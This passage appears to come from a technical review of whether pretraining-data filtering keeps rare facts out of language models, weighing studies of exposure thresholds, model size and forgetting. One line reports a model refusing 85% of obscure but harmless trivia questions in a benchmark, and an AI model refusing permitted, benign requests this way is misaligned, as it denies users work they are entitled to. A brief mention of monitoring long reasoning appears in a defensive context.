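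Fine-tuning experiments offer some direct evidence that larger filtered models learn a missing subject quickly. Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger models improved faster with each step of training on the withheld proteins, although they needed more steps in total because they started further behind. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the document-filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters caught up with its unfiltered counterpart on medical papers after about 100,000 tokens, while the model with 113 million parameters needed 130,000. Fine-tuning delivers this text all at once, though, whereas the documents a filter misses are scattered through a whole training run and may have less effect. Part of what the models learned may also have been the style of medical papers.

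The slowdown is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to filter, or choosing between two filters for the same model. Misuse depends on how much the filtered model knows in absolute terms, because someone who asks it for a dangerous fact gets a correct or incorrect answer regardless of how much more an unfiltered model would have known. Rathi and Radford's results and those of Roland and colleagues are consistent with Shilov and colleagues' warning, since larger filtered models were better at the forgotten subjects than smaller ones.

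The widening gap counts against the idea that large models will soon learn so much from missed text that filtering makes no difference. Up to 5 billion parameters, filtering works better as models grow. If this trend reversed in much larger models, Rathi and Radford think that filtering would still help, because a model with patchy knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give monitoring systems more to detect. That is a reason to keep filtering, although the model might still work out the answer.

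## The view that a handful of documents is too few for any model

If a handful of documents is too few for any model to learn a fact, a filter only has to make the fact rare, and the few documents it misses pose little risk. Shilov and colleagues expect large models to learn from those documents, and Rathi and Radford accept that this could happen. The evidence that a handful is too few comes mainly from Kandpal and colleagues, who first posted their results in November 2022. The largest model in their main analysis, BLOOM-176B, was then one of the largest with public training data.

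### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text to find the documents that named both the main entity in a quiz question and the main entity in its answer. An entity linker recognizes names in text and matches each one to a database entry, so "City of Florence" and "Florence" count as the same place. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents it found were relevant.

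They tested models with 125 million to 176 billion parameters on the questions. Each prompt contained four solved examples and a new question, and the model's answer had to match an accepted answer exactly. BLOOM-176B correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in every model.

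People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. The models also did best on those questions when the prompt included the Wikipedia paragraph with the answer, so they could understand the questions but had not learned the answers. Where the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents naming just one of them did not predict accuracy, so familiar names do not explain the pattern either.

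### Retraining without the documents

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of English web pages, then retrained it from scratch without some of those pages. They grouped questions by document count, picked 100 from each group, and deleted every document that named both entities for any of the chosen questions. This removed about 30% of C4.

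The retrained model did much worse than the original on questions that originally had many documents, but about as badly on questions that had few. This is the most direct evidence for the view, since it suggests the original model had learned almost nothing from those few documents.

However, if a model answers few rare questions correctly, its score can't fall much. With 100 questions per group, a drop from six correct answers to three would be hard to tell from chance. Kandpal and colleagues also ran the experiment at only one model size, about one thirty-seventh the size of BLOOM-176B. BLOOM-176B correctly answered a quarter of the questions with about 10 documents, but the experiment can't show whether it learned those answers from those documents. It may have learned some from text in other languages, which BLOOM also trained on, because Kandpal and colleagues counted only English documents.

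### The forecast of a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of model size. They used only the questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98). They extended the line and estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task.

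On such a line, each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. If it adds s points, the size needed for a given accuracy is

N_needed = N × 10^((target accuracy − current accuracy) / s)

A small error in s greatly changes the required model size because s is in the exponent. Suppose a model correctly answers 15% of questions about lighthouses and the target is 50%. If each tenfold increase in size adds 5 points, the model has to grow by a factor of 10 million. If it adds 6 points, the factor is about 700,000. Kandpal and colleagues' own figures differ by more than that. Their introduction gives one quadrillion parameters as an example, a thousand times fewer than their other figure, and they note that the required size changes with the dataset and the model family.

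To decide what to filter, a developer also needs to know when a model begins to answer some rare questions, but the forecast estimates when it would answer them about as well as a person. The "fewer than 100 documents" group also mixes facts that appear in two documents with facts that appear in ninety.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more text would help. They compared five corpora that different groups had collected in different ways, and found that ranking the questions by document count gave nearly the same order in each (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). A fact that is rare in one corpus is therefore probably rare in the others. But a corpus with ten times as many documents about every fact would produce the same ranking, so this finding does not show that residual documents stay few as corpora grow.

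### Reading a falling threshold off the same curves

The same curves show that larger models answer more questions at any given document count. To see what this means for the exposure threshold, suppose that three models trained on the same text answer questions about when lighthouses opened, and that each document states the year once:

| Documents per lighthouse | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
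|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 100 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The exposure threshold, where a model's column reaches 50%, falls from 1,000 documents for the smallest model to about 320 for the middle one and 100 for the largest. All three models usually fail at 10 documents, but since the threshold falls with model size, this doesn't show that 10 documents is too few for any model.

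In this example, accuracy rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in documents and by 10 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If we call these gains b and c, then

exposure threshold ∝ N^(−c/b)

Here c/b is one half, so a model ten times as large needs about a third as many documents.

Real curves are less regular, but they can be read the same way. On a logarithmic scale of documents, a straight line between BLOOM-176B's two accuracy figures crosses 50% at about 3,000 documents. Only a third of the counted documents contained the answer, so that is closer to 1,000 exposures. BLOOM-560M never reaches 50%. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M, so the smaller model must have answered fewer than 25% correctly. Over a 300-fold increase in model size, the threshold fell from more than 100,000 documents,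 if the smaller model has a threshold at all, to a few thousand.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a similar trend in models' internal representations. They took 25 relations, such as a country and its largest city, and tested whether a single linear formula could turn a model's representation of any country into that of its largest city. Such formulas worked reliably once the paired names in a relation had appeared together an average of about 4,000 times for a model with 1 billion parameters, 2,000 times for one with 6 billion and 1,000 times for one with 7 billion. Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to draw conclusions from. The counts are also averages over whole relations, and a model can know a fact without representing it in this linear form, so the counts are weak evidence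 of how many documents a model needs to learn a single obscure fact.

Huang and colleagues also found that the internal features needed for the two inserted tasks were better developed in larger models and when the tasks were inserted more often.

### Different designs trained on the same text

The BLOOM curves are based on rough document counts. Christoph and colleagues counted by sentence and trained every model on the same text, about 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They trained GPT-2, Llama, xLSTM and Mamba2 models at two sizes each. The first two are transformers, the standard design for language models, while the other two process text using a running summary of what came before.

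For each fact, the researchers counted the sentences that named both its subject and its object. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. For the capital of Uganda, a model scored a complete statement for each possible city, and its answer was the statement to which it assigned the highest probability.

To summarize the results, Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer after x mentions:

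P(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Each model has its own α, and a higher value means that the model learns more from each mention. Setting P to one half gives an exposure threshold of 1.76^(1/α) − 1. Christoph and colleagues did not report thresholds, but their values of α imply these:

| Design | Smaller model | Mentions for an even chance | Larger model | Mentions for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
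| Llama | 208 million | 240 | 360 million | 110 |
| Mamba2 | 172 million | 660 | 432 million | 210 |
| xLSTM | 247 million | 710 | 406 million | 280 |
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 840 | 355 million | 320 |

In every design, the threshold more than halved even though the larger model was only 1.6 to 2.5 times the size of the smaller one. This fall is slightly steeper than in the experiments on invented biographies, and it is good evidence that the trend also holds for real facts in natural prose. The exact thresholds are uncertain, though, because Christoph and colleagues trained each model only once and the curve is so flat that raising the small GPT-2's α from 0.084 to 0.089 would cut its threshold from 840 mentions to about 570.

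Design mattered as much as size. The small Llama needed fewer than a third as many mentions as a GPT-2 with almost the same number of parameters, and it scored better overall than the larger GPT-2 and xLSTM models. A small proxy model with a different design from the full-sized one can therefore mislead a developer, apart from any effect of the difference in size.

The larger models' advantage came from the rarer facts. On facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, the larger Llama answered 32.7% correctly and the smaller one 29.1%. On more frequent facts, the smaller one did slightly better.

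According to the fitted curve, the chance of a correct answer is 12% for a fact with no counted mentions. After five, it rises to 27% in the small Llama and 29% in the larger one. But a curve of this form always rises fastest at the start, whatever the data near zero look like. The counts also miss facts spread over two sentences, so a fact with five counted mentions may have had more than five exposures. Picking the right city from a list is also easier than naming it.

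These thresholds are not comparable to BLOOM-176B's much higher figure of 3,000 documents. BLOOM had to answer without being given options, its counts include many documents that do not state the fact, and it trained on a far larger corpus, which may dilute rare facts. Christoph and colleagues tested only models with fewer than half a billion parameters and left open whether the trend continues above a billion.

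### Verified counts of one to five documents

Kandpal and colleagues grouped facts by document count in powers of ten, which is coarse for judging a handful of documents. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) made a separate group for facts with one to five documents and checked the documents more carefully. For each question, they searched the 97 million pages of FineWeb-Edu for the 100 best matches and kept those that contained the answer. They then used a language model to check the passage around each answer and remove coincidental matches. They tested small models from the nanochat family, which were trained on this corpus.

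Closed-book accuracy in the models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters was more than twice as high on questions with over 50 verified documents as on questions with one to five. On Natural Questions, the 1.9-billion-parameter models averaged about 20% across all questions that the corpus could answer. One of these models answered only 0.8% correctly when the search found no valid document, so lucky guesses explain very little of its success. This also makes it less likely that BLOOM's 25% came mainly from guessing.

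The 561-million-parameter models answered almost nothing correctly and did no better on frequent facts than on rare ones. Even with a passage containing the answer in the prompt, they got only 2% to 3% of the Natural Questions right, while the 1.9-billion-parameter models given the same help got about half. The small models apparently could not do the question-answering task at all, so their scores don't measure what they had learned. This is a simpler explanation than the one Gu, Jedidi and Lin suggest, which is that models this small lack the capacity to memorize the answers. A developer who quizzes a small filtered model could likewise mistake a general weakness for missing knowledge.

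### Testing the forecast on later models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether recall of rare facts still depends on model size in much newer and larger models. Li asked 201 models 1,400 questions, grouped into seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway. The fifth asks when Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Other questions name a computer scientist and ask for their research field and one related work, colleague or institution.

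The main analysis uses 93 models with published weights and known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation between models. The straight-line relationship that Kandpal and colleagues found within BLOOM therefore appears across developers and in models up to nine times as large as BLOOM-176B.

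Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy on obscure facts at a given model size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that tests reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Better training methods have made small models much better at reasoning but have not noticeably increased their knowledge of obscure facts. Li attributes the lack of factual improvement to a limit on how many bits of information each parameter can store. For a developer using proxy runs, a modern small model is therefore still a poor guide to what a large one would learn.

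Li also compared two ways of measuring size in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, but use only a few for each token, so they have far more parameters in total than are active at any moment. Total size explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and active size only 41%. Total size is therefore the better guide to which rare facts such a model could learn, even if it needs no more compute per token than a much smaller model.

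Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the first version of the analysis and found two serious faults. The code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and this inflated the scores of small models that guessed a lot. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, including a quarter of those about researchers. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and later dropped the penalty for wrong answers and 89 of the questions.

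Sturgeon and Chan found a gain of about 15 points per tenfold increase in size in every reasonable subset of the open models. The effect of release date stayed close to zero when they controlled for developer and model family. They found that total size was a better predictor than active size, though they think part of the gap is an artefact, because most of the models had similar numbers of active parameters.

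### How much of the result comes from the choice of questions

The test is circular in a way that these corrections do not fix. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six "landmark" models of increasing size answered them correctly, not by counting documents. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not. Li also dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates, reasoning that they were probably ambiguous.

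This selection largely fixes the size of the gain. By construction, the smallest landmark, with half a billion parameters, has learned one of the seven tiers, and the landmark with a trillion has learned five. That four-tier difference equals 57 percentage points over 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or about 17 points for each. Li's figure of 15.9 is close to that and mainly reflects how Li spaced the tiers, so it should not be used to predict how quickly models learn facts with any particular number of documents.

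The direction of the trend is real, however. Of the 93 models, 88 were not used to choose the questions. If size had no effect on knowledge of rare facts, choosing questions based on what a few models had learned would not make dozens of models from other developers rank in order of size. The selection does hide how often a small model has learned a fact that a larger one hasn't. Some of the dropped questions may have been clear ones about facts that only the smaller model had learned, perhaps because its training text covered them better.

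Li also lacked document counts and had to rely on substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. Page views predicted fairly well which facts models knew (a correlation of 0.77 across the 78 questions that had this data), but popularity is an imperfect guide to how often text states a given fact. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of questions about names right but only 47% of questions about founding years. Every article about a famous bridge names it, but few give the year it opened.

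### Slow averages and fast individual facts

The gain from size varied between Li's tiers. Among the open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 30 points in the fourth tier, 8 in the sixth, and only 2 in the seventh. Li's explanation is that accuracy on each tier follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, staying low at first, then rising quickly over a limited range of sizes, then leveling off. Averaging several such curves with different starting points gives nearly a straight line.

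This offers another reading of Kandpal and colleagues' forecast. Their slow, steady trend could be the sum of many quick transitions, each for different facts at a different model size. Li's tiers don't prove this, because the questions were chosen by whether the landmark models answered them correctly, which makes the transitions look sharper than they are. The possibility still matters for filtering, because if it is right, a ten- to hundredfold increase in size could take a model from almost never recalling a certain fact to usually recalling it, while average accuracy on rare facts barely moved. The forecast that good average performance requires a quintillion parameters would then be a poor guide to when a model learns any one fact.

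Direct questioning can also miss knowledge that a model has. On the sixth tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of questions correctly when it replied at once and 46.4% when it first reasoned at length. This gap is extreme; across 30 pairs of tests, reasoning added only 2.3 points on average. Refusals can also hide knowledge, because Li scores a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Kandpal and colleagues had their models answer immediately, so their figures may understate what those models had learned, though probably not by much.

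### What remains of the view

The view is fairly accurate as a claim about averages, since most models do not know most facts that appear in only a few documents. BLOOM-176B was still far below a 50% chance of answering correctly when a fact appeared in about 10 documents. Even the best closed models correctly answered only about 22% to 28% of the questions in Li's hardest tier, and some of those answers were probably guesses.

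BLOOM-176B needs about 3,000 documents for an even chance of learning a fact. For a larger version to need only 10, that threshold would have to fall by a factor of 300. At the rate measured on the invented biographies, this would take about 25 trillion parameters. Merullo and colleagues' two models trained on the same corpus suggest a slower fall, which would put the figure above 500 trillion. Both estimates assume that the corpus stays the same and extend a trend far beyond the sizes at which anyone measured it. They are still thousands of times lower than a quintillion, mainly because they are for an even chance instead of human-level accuracy, but they are well above the 1.6 trillion parameters of the largest open model in Li's test.

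The view is probably wrong as a claim about every model and every fact. An average accuracy of 25% at 10 documents means that the model knew some of these facts and not others. If a filter leaves about 10 documents on each of 200 lighthouses, a model with that accuracy would know when 50 of them opened. A smaller model with an accuracy of 5% would know 10. Both are well below 50%, but the larger model has learned five times as many facts from the same remaining documents. A developer who needs to keep a few particular facts out of a model can't rely on the average, because it doesn't show which facts the model will learn.

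Document counts alone also can't explain why a few exposures usually fail to teach a model a fact. The model may never learn the fact, or it may learn it and then forget it before the next exposure. To tell these apart, researchers have to control when the model sees the fact and repeatedly test the model on it during training.

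## What happens to a fact between exposures

If models fail to learn a rare fact because they forget it between exposures, a larger model could learn it just by retaining the effect of one document until it trains on the next.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked individual facts during the training of OLMo, a family of models with public training data and public intermediate versions. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars under a politician named Zorgon. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted the passages into ordinary batches of text. A third of the passages appeared once, a third ten times in identical words, and a third ten times in different wordings. The repeats came 100 steps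 apart (a step is one update of the model on one batch), and 1,500 steps of ordinary text followed.

After every step, Chang and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some had endings that required combining several sentences.

The probability jumped within a few dozen steps of each exposure, then declined as training continued on ordinary text. When a passage reappeared soon enough, the next jump started from a higher point, so the gains accumulated.

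The jump was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model, even when both models used the same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. The jump did not grow as training went on, and was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. Larger models therefore gain more from each exposure because of their size rather than longer training. Chang and colleagues did not test whether the models would produce the answers, so the experiment doesn't give an exposure threshold.

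### The longest gap a model can bridge

Chang and colleagues call the decline a power law, but the line they fit is logarithmic. The share of the gain that remains falls by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure:

R(t) ≈ a · log₁₀(τ / t)

Here R(t) is the share of the gain left after t steps, a is the share lost per tenfold increase in t, and τ is the number of steps after which nothing is left. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, tested on exact sentences from repeated passages, a is 0.25 and τ is about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. About 60% of the gain remains after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

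Their learnability threshold is the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact, and they estimate it by τ. It is a length of time, unlike the exposure threshold, which is a count. If exposures come further apart than τ, the model loses what it gained from each one before the next, and more training at the same rate of exposure doesn't help.

Even below the threshold, only so much can accumulate. Suppose the gains from separate exposures add up and each fades according to the formula. Exposures more than τ steps old contribute nothing, so the total levels off. If a page with the opening year of a lighthouse appears every 2,500 steps, the total just before the next page settles at about 0.9 times a single jump. If it appears every 250 steps, the total settles at about 10 jumps. If it appears every 30,000 steps, nothing remains by the next page.

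This would explain why a fact's share of the corpus can matter more than the number of documents that contain it. If those documents are spread evenly through a corpus of D tokens, the gap between them is shorter than τ only when there are more than D/τ of them. With a τ of 105 billion tokens, that threshold is about 20 documents for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens and about 40 for a corpus twice that size. This could also plausibly explain the dilution that Wei and colleagues found in larger corpora.

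The figure of 25,000 steps is an extrapolation, because Chang and colleagues followed the decline for only 1,500 steps. They also warn that the real threshold probably varies from fact to fact and may differ from their estimates.

Documents are not always spread evenly through training, and the effect of one that appears near the end has little time to fade. Wei and colleagues tested this by training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserting texts only during certain stretches. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, although it had seen some up to 256 times. Models that saw the texts only in the last quarter memorized more than models that saw them spread over the whole run. A few residual documents could therefore do more harm than their average spacing suggests if they fall late in training.

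### Copies, paraphrases and batch size

Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases on every kind of test sentence. But in the 7-billion-parameter model the effect of copies faded faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the two effects were nearly equal. Copies helped most with exact sentences, while paraphrases helped almost as much with reworded sentences as with exact ones.

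Chang and colleagues cite this as one reason that removing duplicates from a corpus improves models. Their results for the smaller model fit this explanation less well. For each tenfold increase in time since exposure, the 1-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens lost 26 percentage points of its gain on reworded sentences if it had seen paraphrases, and 22 if it had seen copies. Paraphrases may protect against forgetting only in larger models, or the difference may be noise.

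There is better evidence that varied wording makes a fact easier to retrieve. Wei and colleagues trained one model with 8 billion parameters on paraphrased biographies and another on exact copies. When the number of repetitions was high, the model trained on paraphrases was better at recalling personal details from the person's name alone. So ten documents by different writers that a filter misses are probably worse than ten copies of one page, even if the copies raise the probability of their own wording more.

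When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the jumps grew, but τ for exact sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Most of this drop occurs because the smaller batches require sixteen times as many steps for the same amount of text. Measured in steps, τ fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. Forgetting seems to depend mainly on the number of updates that follow an exposure, not the amount of text. A proxy run that uses smaller batches than the full-sized run would therefore forget rare facts sooner, apart from any effect of model size.

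### Whether larger models forget more slowly

Chang and colleagues report the point at which gains would vanish for both model sizes. Converted to billions of tokens, their estimates for the models at 500 billion tokens are:

| Test sentence | Repeated as | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Copies | 40 | 105 |
| Reworded | Copies | 39 | 95 |
| Combines several sentences | Copies | 49 | 209 |
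| Exact | Paraphrases | 13 | 234 |
| Reworded | Paraphrases | 22 | 87 |
| Combines several sentences | Paraphrases | 52 | 759 |

On these figures, the larger model can retain a fact over a gap 2.5 to 18 times as long as the smaller model can. If 30 pages in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens give a lighthouse's opening year, they are about 67 billion tokens apart on average. Over that gap, the smaller model would lose what it had learned from one page before reaching the next, while the larger model would retain some of it.

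Learning rate confounds the comparison, because the smaller model's was 1.6 times as high and a higher rate speeds up forgetting. Chang and colleagues saw this effect within the 7-billion-parameter model, which seemed to forget more slowly late in training, but the advantage disappeared when they held the learning rate constant.

The paper's numbers allow a fairer comparison, between the smaller model at 1.5 trillion tokens and the larger model at 500 billion, because the smaller model's learning rate had by then fallen to almost exactly the larger model's. The larger model's gap is still longer on five of the six tests and about the same on the sixth, though on most tests by a smaller factor than in the table. Both versions lose about the same share per tenfold increase in time.

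There is good evidence that larger models gain more from each exposure to a fact, but only suggestive evidence that they forget it more slowly. The larger gain matters even without slower forgetting, because a larger model that loses the same share of it still has more left when the next document arrives.

Studies of fine-tuning disagree about whether larger models forget less. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), smaller models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and larger ones kept more. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting across most abilities after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Neither study closely matches the case of a rare fact in pretraining, where the fact and the text that overwrites it come from the same data mixture.

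### How common material crowds out rare material

Chang and colleagues measured forgetting but didn't explain why model size should affect it. Huang and colleagues, whose two inserted tasks were discussed earlier as evidence for sample efficiency, propose that training on common material keeps changing the parameters a rare task needs, and that a larger model has enough capacity for both.

They worked out the theory on a simple network that learns 32 tasks at once. Each task consists of several features, which are patterns that the network has to represent to do the task well. The strength of a feature is how much the error on its task falls when the network represents it. A network of width N has room for N features, and the best it can do is to keep the N with the highest utility:

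utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose that 72% of the training examples are about weather, 25% about football and 3% about lighthouses. In each subject the first feature has a strength of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The features then rank as follows:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather, first | 0.720 |
| 2 | Football, first | 0.250 |
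| 3 | Weather, second | 0.180 |
| 4 | Weather, third | 0.080 |
| 5 | Football, second | 0.063 |
| 6 | Weather, fourth | 0.045 |
| 7 | Lighthouses, first | 0.030 |
| 8 | Weather, fifth | 0.029 |

A network of width 6 uses all its capacity for weather and football. It could represent lighthouses, but only by dropping a feature that reduces the total error more. At width 7, the first lighthouse feature appears. Huang and colleagues call this the critical width, the smallest width at which the rare feature has higher utility than the least useful common feature it would displace. If lighthouses made up only 1.5% of the examples, the critical width would be 11.

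The rule describes where training ends up, but the path there depends on how strongly common material changes the network. An example changes a network only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. In a wide network, errors on common tasks shrink until those tasks produce only weak updates, so what the network has learned about a rare task stays in place. A narrow network always leaves some of the common material unlearned, and that material keeps producing strong updates that undo what the last rare example taught.

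The simplest case is one neuron shared by a common task and a rare one. After a rare example, each common example pulls the neuron back, and the share of the rare task's gain that survives a gap of G steps is about

e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.001, a gap of 500 steps leaves 37% of the gain, and a gap of 5,000 leaves 0.005%. With two neurons, each settles on one task and the rare task is safe. Real language models forget much more gradually than this. In the logarithmic decline that Chang and colleagues measured, a gap ten times as long costs only about another 25 percentage points.

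Huang and colleagues tested the account by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned a little of the task from each batch and forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving.

An earlier result by Gu and colleagues fits the utility rule better than it fits a fixed learnability threshold. They trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mixture in which invented biographies made up a fifth of the text. Even when they extended training until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, its accuracy stayed near zero. The exposures were only about 170 million tokens apart, less than a hundredth of most of the gaps that Chang and colleagues estimated a model with 1 billion parameters could bridge. Unless very small models forget enormously faster, the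 obstacle was competition for the model's limited capacity, so retention depends on storage as much as on the time between exposures.

### Planted tasks in real pretraining

Huang and colleagues tested the account in their OLMo language models, which have 4 million to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. In the comparison task, 100 unrelated words had a hidden order. Each example gave two of the words and a label for whether the first came before the second. The researchers used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing, so a model could pass the test only by working out the order.

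The effect of model size depended on how often task examples appeared in training. With 10 to 100 examples in every batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task at any given loss on ordinary text, so larger models only learned faster. With one example per batch, the small models stopped improving on the task one after another, while the larger ones continued to improve.

Huang and colleagues next held the total number of examples fixed and changed only the gaps. One run had one example in every batch, another had 10 examples in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 examples in every hundredth. Wider gaps led to a higher final loss on the task. Forgetting during the gaps would produce this result, but bunching could produce some of it too, because a hundred examples in a single batch result in one update instead of a hundred, and one update can change the model only by a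 limited amount.

Tracking the models between injections gives more direct evidence. When 100 examples were injected every 100 batches, larger models kept more of their improvement until the next injection.

Huang and colleagues also examined the updates to the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the comparison task. They calculated the direction in which the whole set of examples would push these neurons, then compared it with the actual updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

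Batches that contained the task had a similarity to the task direction of 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. These similarities are small because most of each batch was ordinary text. For the part of the update due to ordinary text, the similarity averaged less than 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches, so unrelated text kept moving the same neurons along the direction that the task depended on.

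This supports the idea that rare material is subject to less interference in larger models, but part of the difference is geometric. Random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, and the smallest model's layers are about a tenth as wide as those of the largest, which alone would make chance overlaps about three times as large. Extra dimensions are also part of the extra room that larger models have, so the geometry doesn't refute the explanation. However, the measurement would probably have come out much the same whether or not interference was what stopped the small model from learning.

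Even the rarest task has roughly 5,000 examples, which still limits what these experiments can show about residual documents. The limit may be less severe than that count suggests, because each example names two of the 100 words, so each word appears only about 100 times. A word's place in an arbitrary order is much like a fact, and in that sense 100 exposures is the fairer count. That is still well above a handful, and every example also helps to place the other words. Huang and colleagues note that they did not test extreme frequencies, models above 4 billion parameters or models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal.

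### From one exposure to thirty-two

The most careful study of very low counts is *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), in which Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training. The model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They kept the developer's data in its original order and only added new documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to choose which document from each pair to add. The developer's original run shows what the model would have been like without the added documents.

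Among documents that were new to the model, a single exposure raised the log probability by 0.022 nats per token on average, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The effect was small but reliable, since the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. Part of the trace faded quickly:

| Updates since the exposure | Tokens since the exposure | Share of the peak that remained |
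|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 2–4 billion | 68% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 8–13 billion | 39% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 25–34 billion | 19% |

These shares are upper limits, because Banaei and colleagues had a saved version of the model only every 1,000 updates and so missed the true peak. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a line that would reach zero after about 75 billion tokens. This rough extrapolation from real documents is of the same order of magnitude as the estimates Chang and colleagues made with invented documents for a model of that size.

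A document's position in the run made little difference to the final result. Early documents left a peak about four times as high as late ones, because the learning rate was falling towards zero. But only 21% of the early peak survived, compared with 82% of the late one, so the two effects nearly cancelled. Banaei and colleagues stress that this balance depends on the learning-rate schedule, so other runs could favour late documents, as Wei and colleagues' timing runs did.

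For scientific papers, they also varied the number of exposures. The effect grew nearly in proportion to that number, from 0.023 nats per token after one exposure to 0.159 after eight and 0.726 after thirty-two. Even a single exposure had an effect, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. The copies were spread over 50 billion tokens, which was close enough together for the gains to accumulate, as Chang and colleagues' account predicts.

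Even thirty-two exposures only about doubled the probability of an average token, and an answer that goes from 1% to 2% is still one the model almost never gives. The tokens that state a fact may gain more than the average, since much of a document is predictable, but Banaei and colleagues did not test the model with questions. They also found that the log-probability of papers the model had never seen rose by 0.042 nats per token, more than a single exposure added, apparently because so many other papers had been inserted. Training can therefore lower the loss on a subject by adapting the model to a kind of text, without teaching it what any one document states.

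Other studies did test models' answers. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters answered multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Accuracy rose quickly over about the first 300 exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. That is far more than a handful of exposures, and the models were small.

At the other extreme, Wei and colleagues found that inserting a question and its answer from the PopQA quiz just once into 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on such questions. But PopQA covers real facts, which other pages in the corpus may also have stated, so the model may have seen a fact many times before it reached the inserted copy.

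Size makes a difference at low counts too. Wei and colleagues inserted texts between 1 and 256 times and detected memorization after fewer copies in models with 8 billion parameters than in models with 1 billion. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to answer search queries with web addresses. After 16 exposures to each pair of query and address, the smallest model ranked the right page first for 67% of the queries it had trained on. The largest reached 64% after two exposures. A model 23 times as large therefore needed about an eighth as many exposures to do nearly as well. At that rate, a tenfold increase in size would cut the number to roughly between a quarter and a fifth. That is a weaker effect than the fourteenfold reduction implied by Gu and colleagues' biographies, but it also shows larger models needing fewer exposures, and at counts much closer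 to those a filter leaves.

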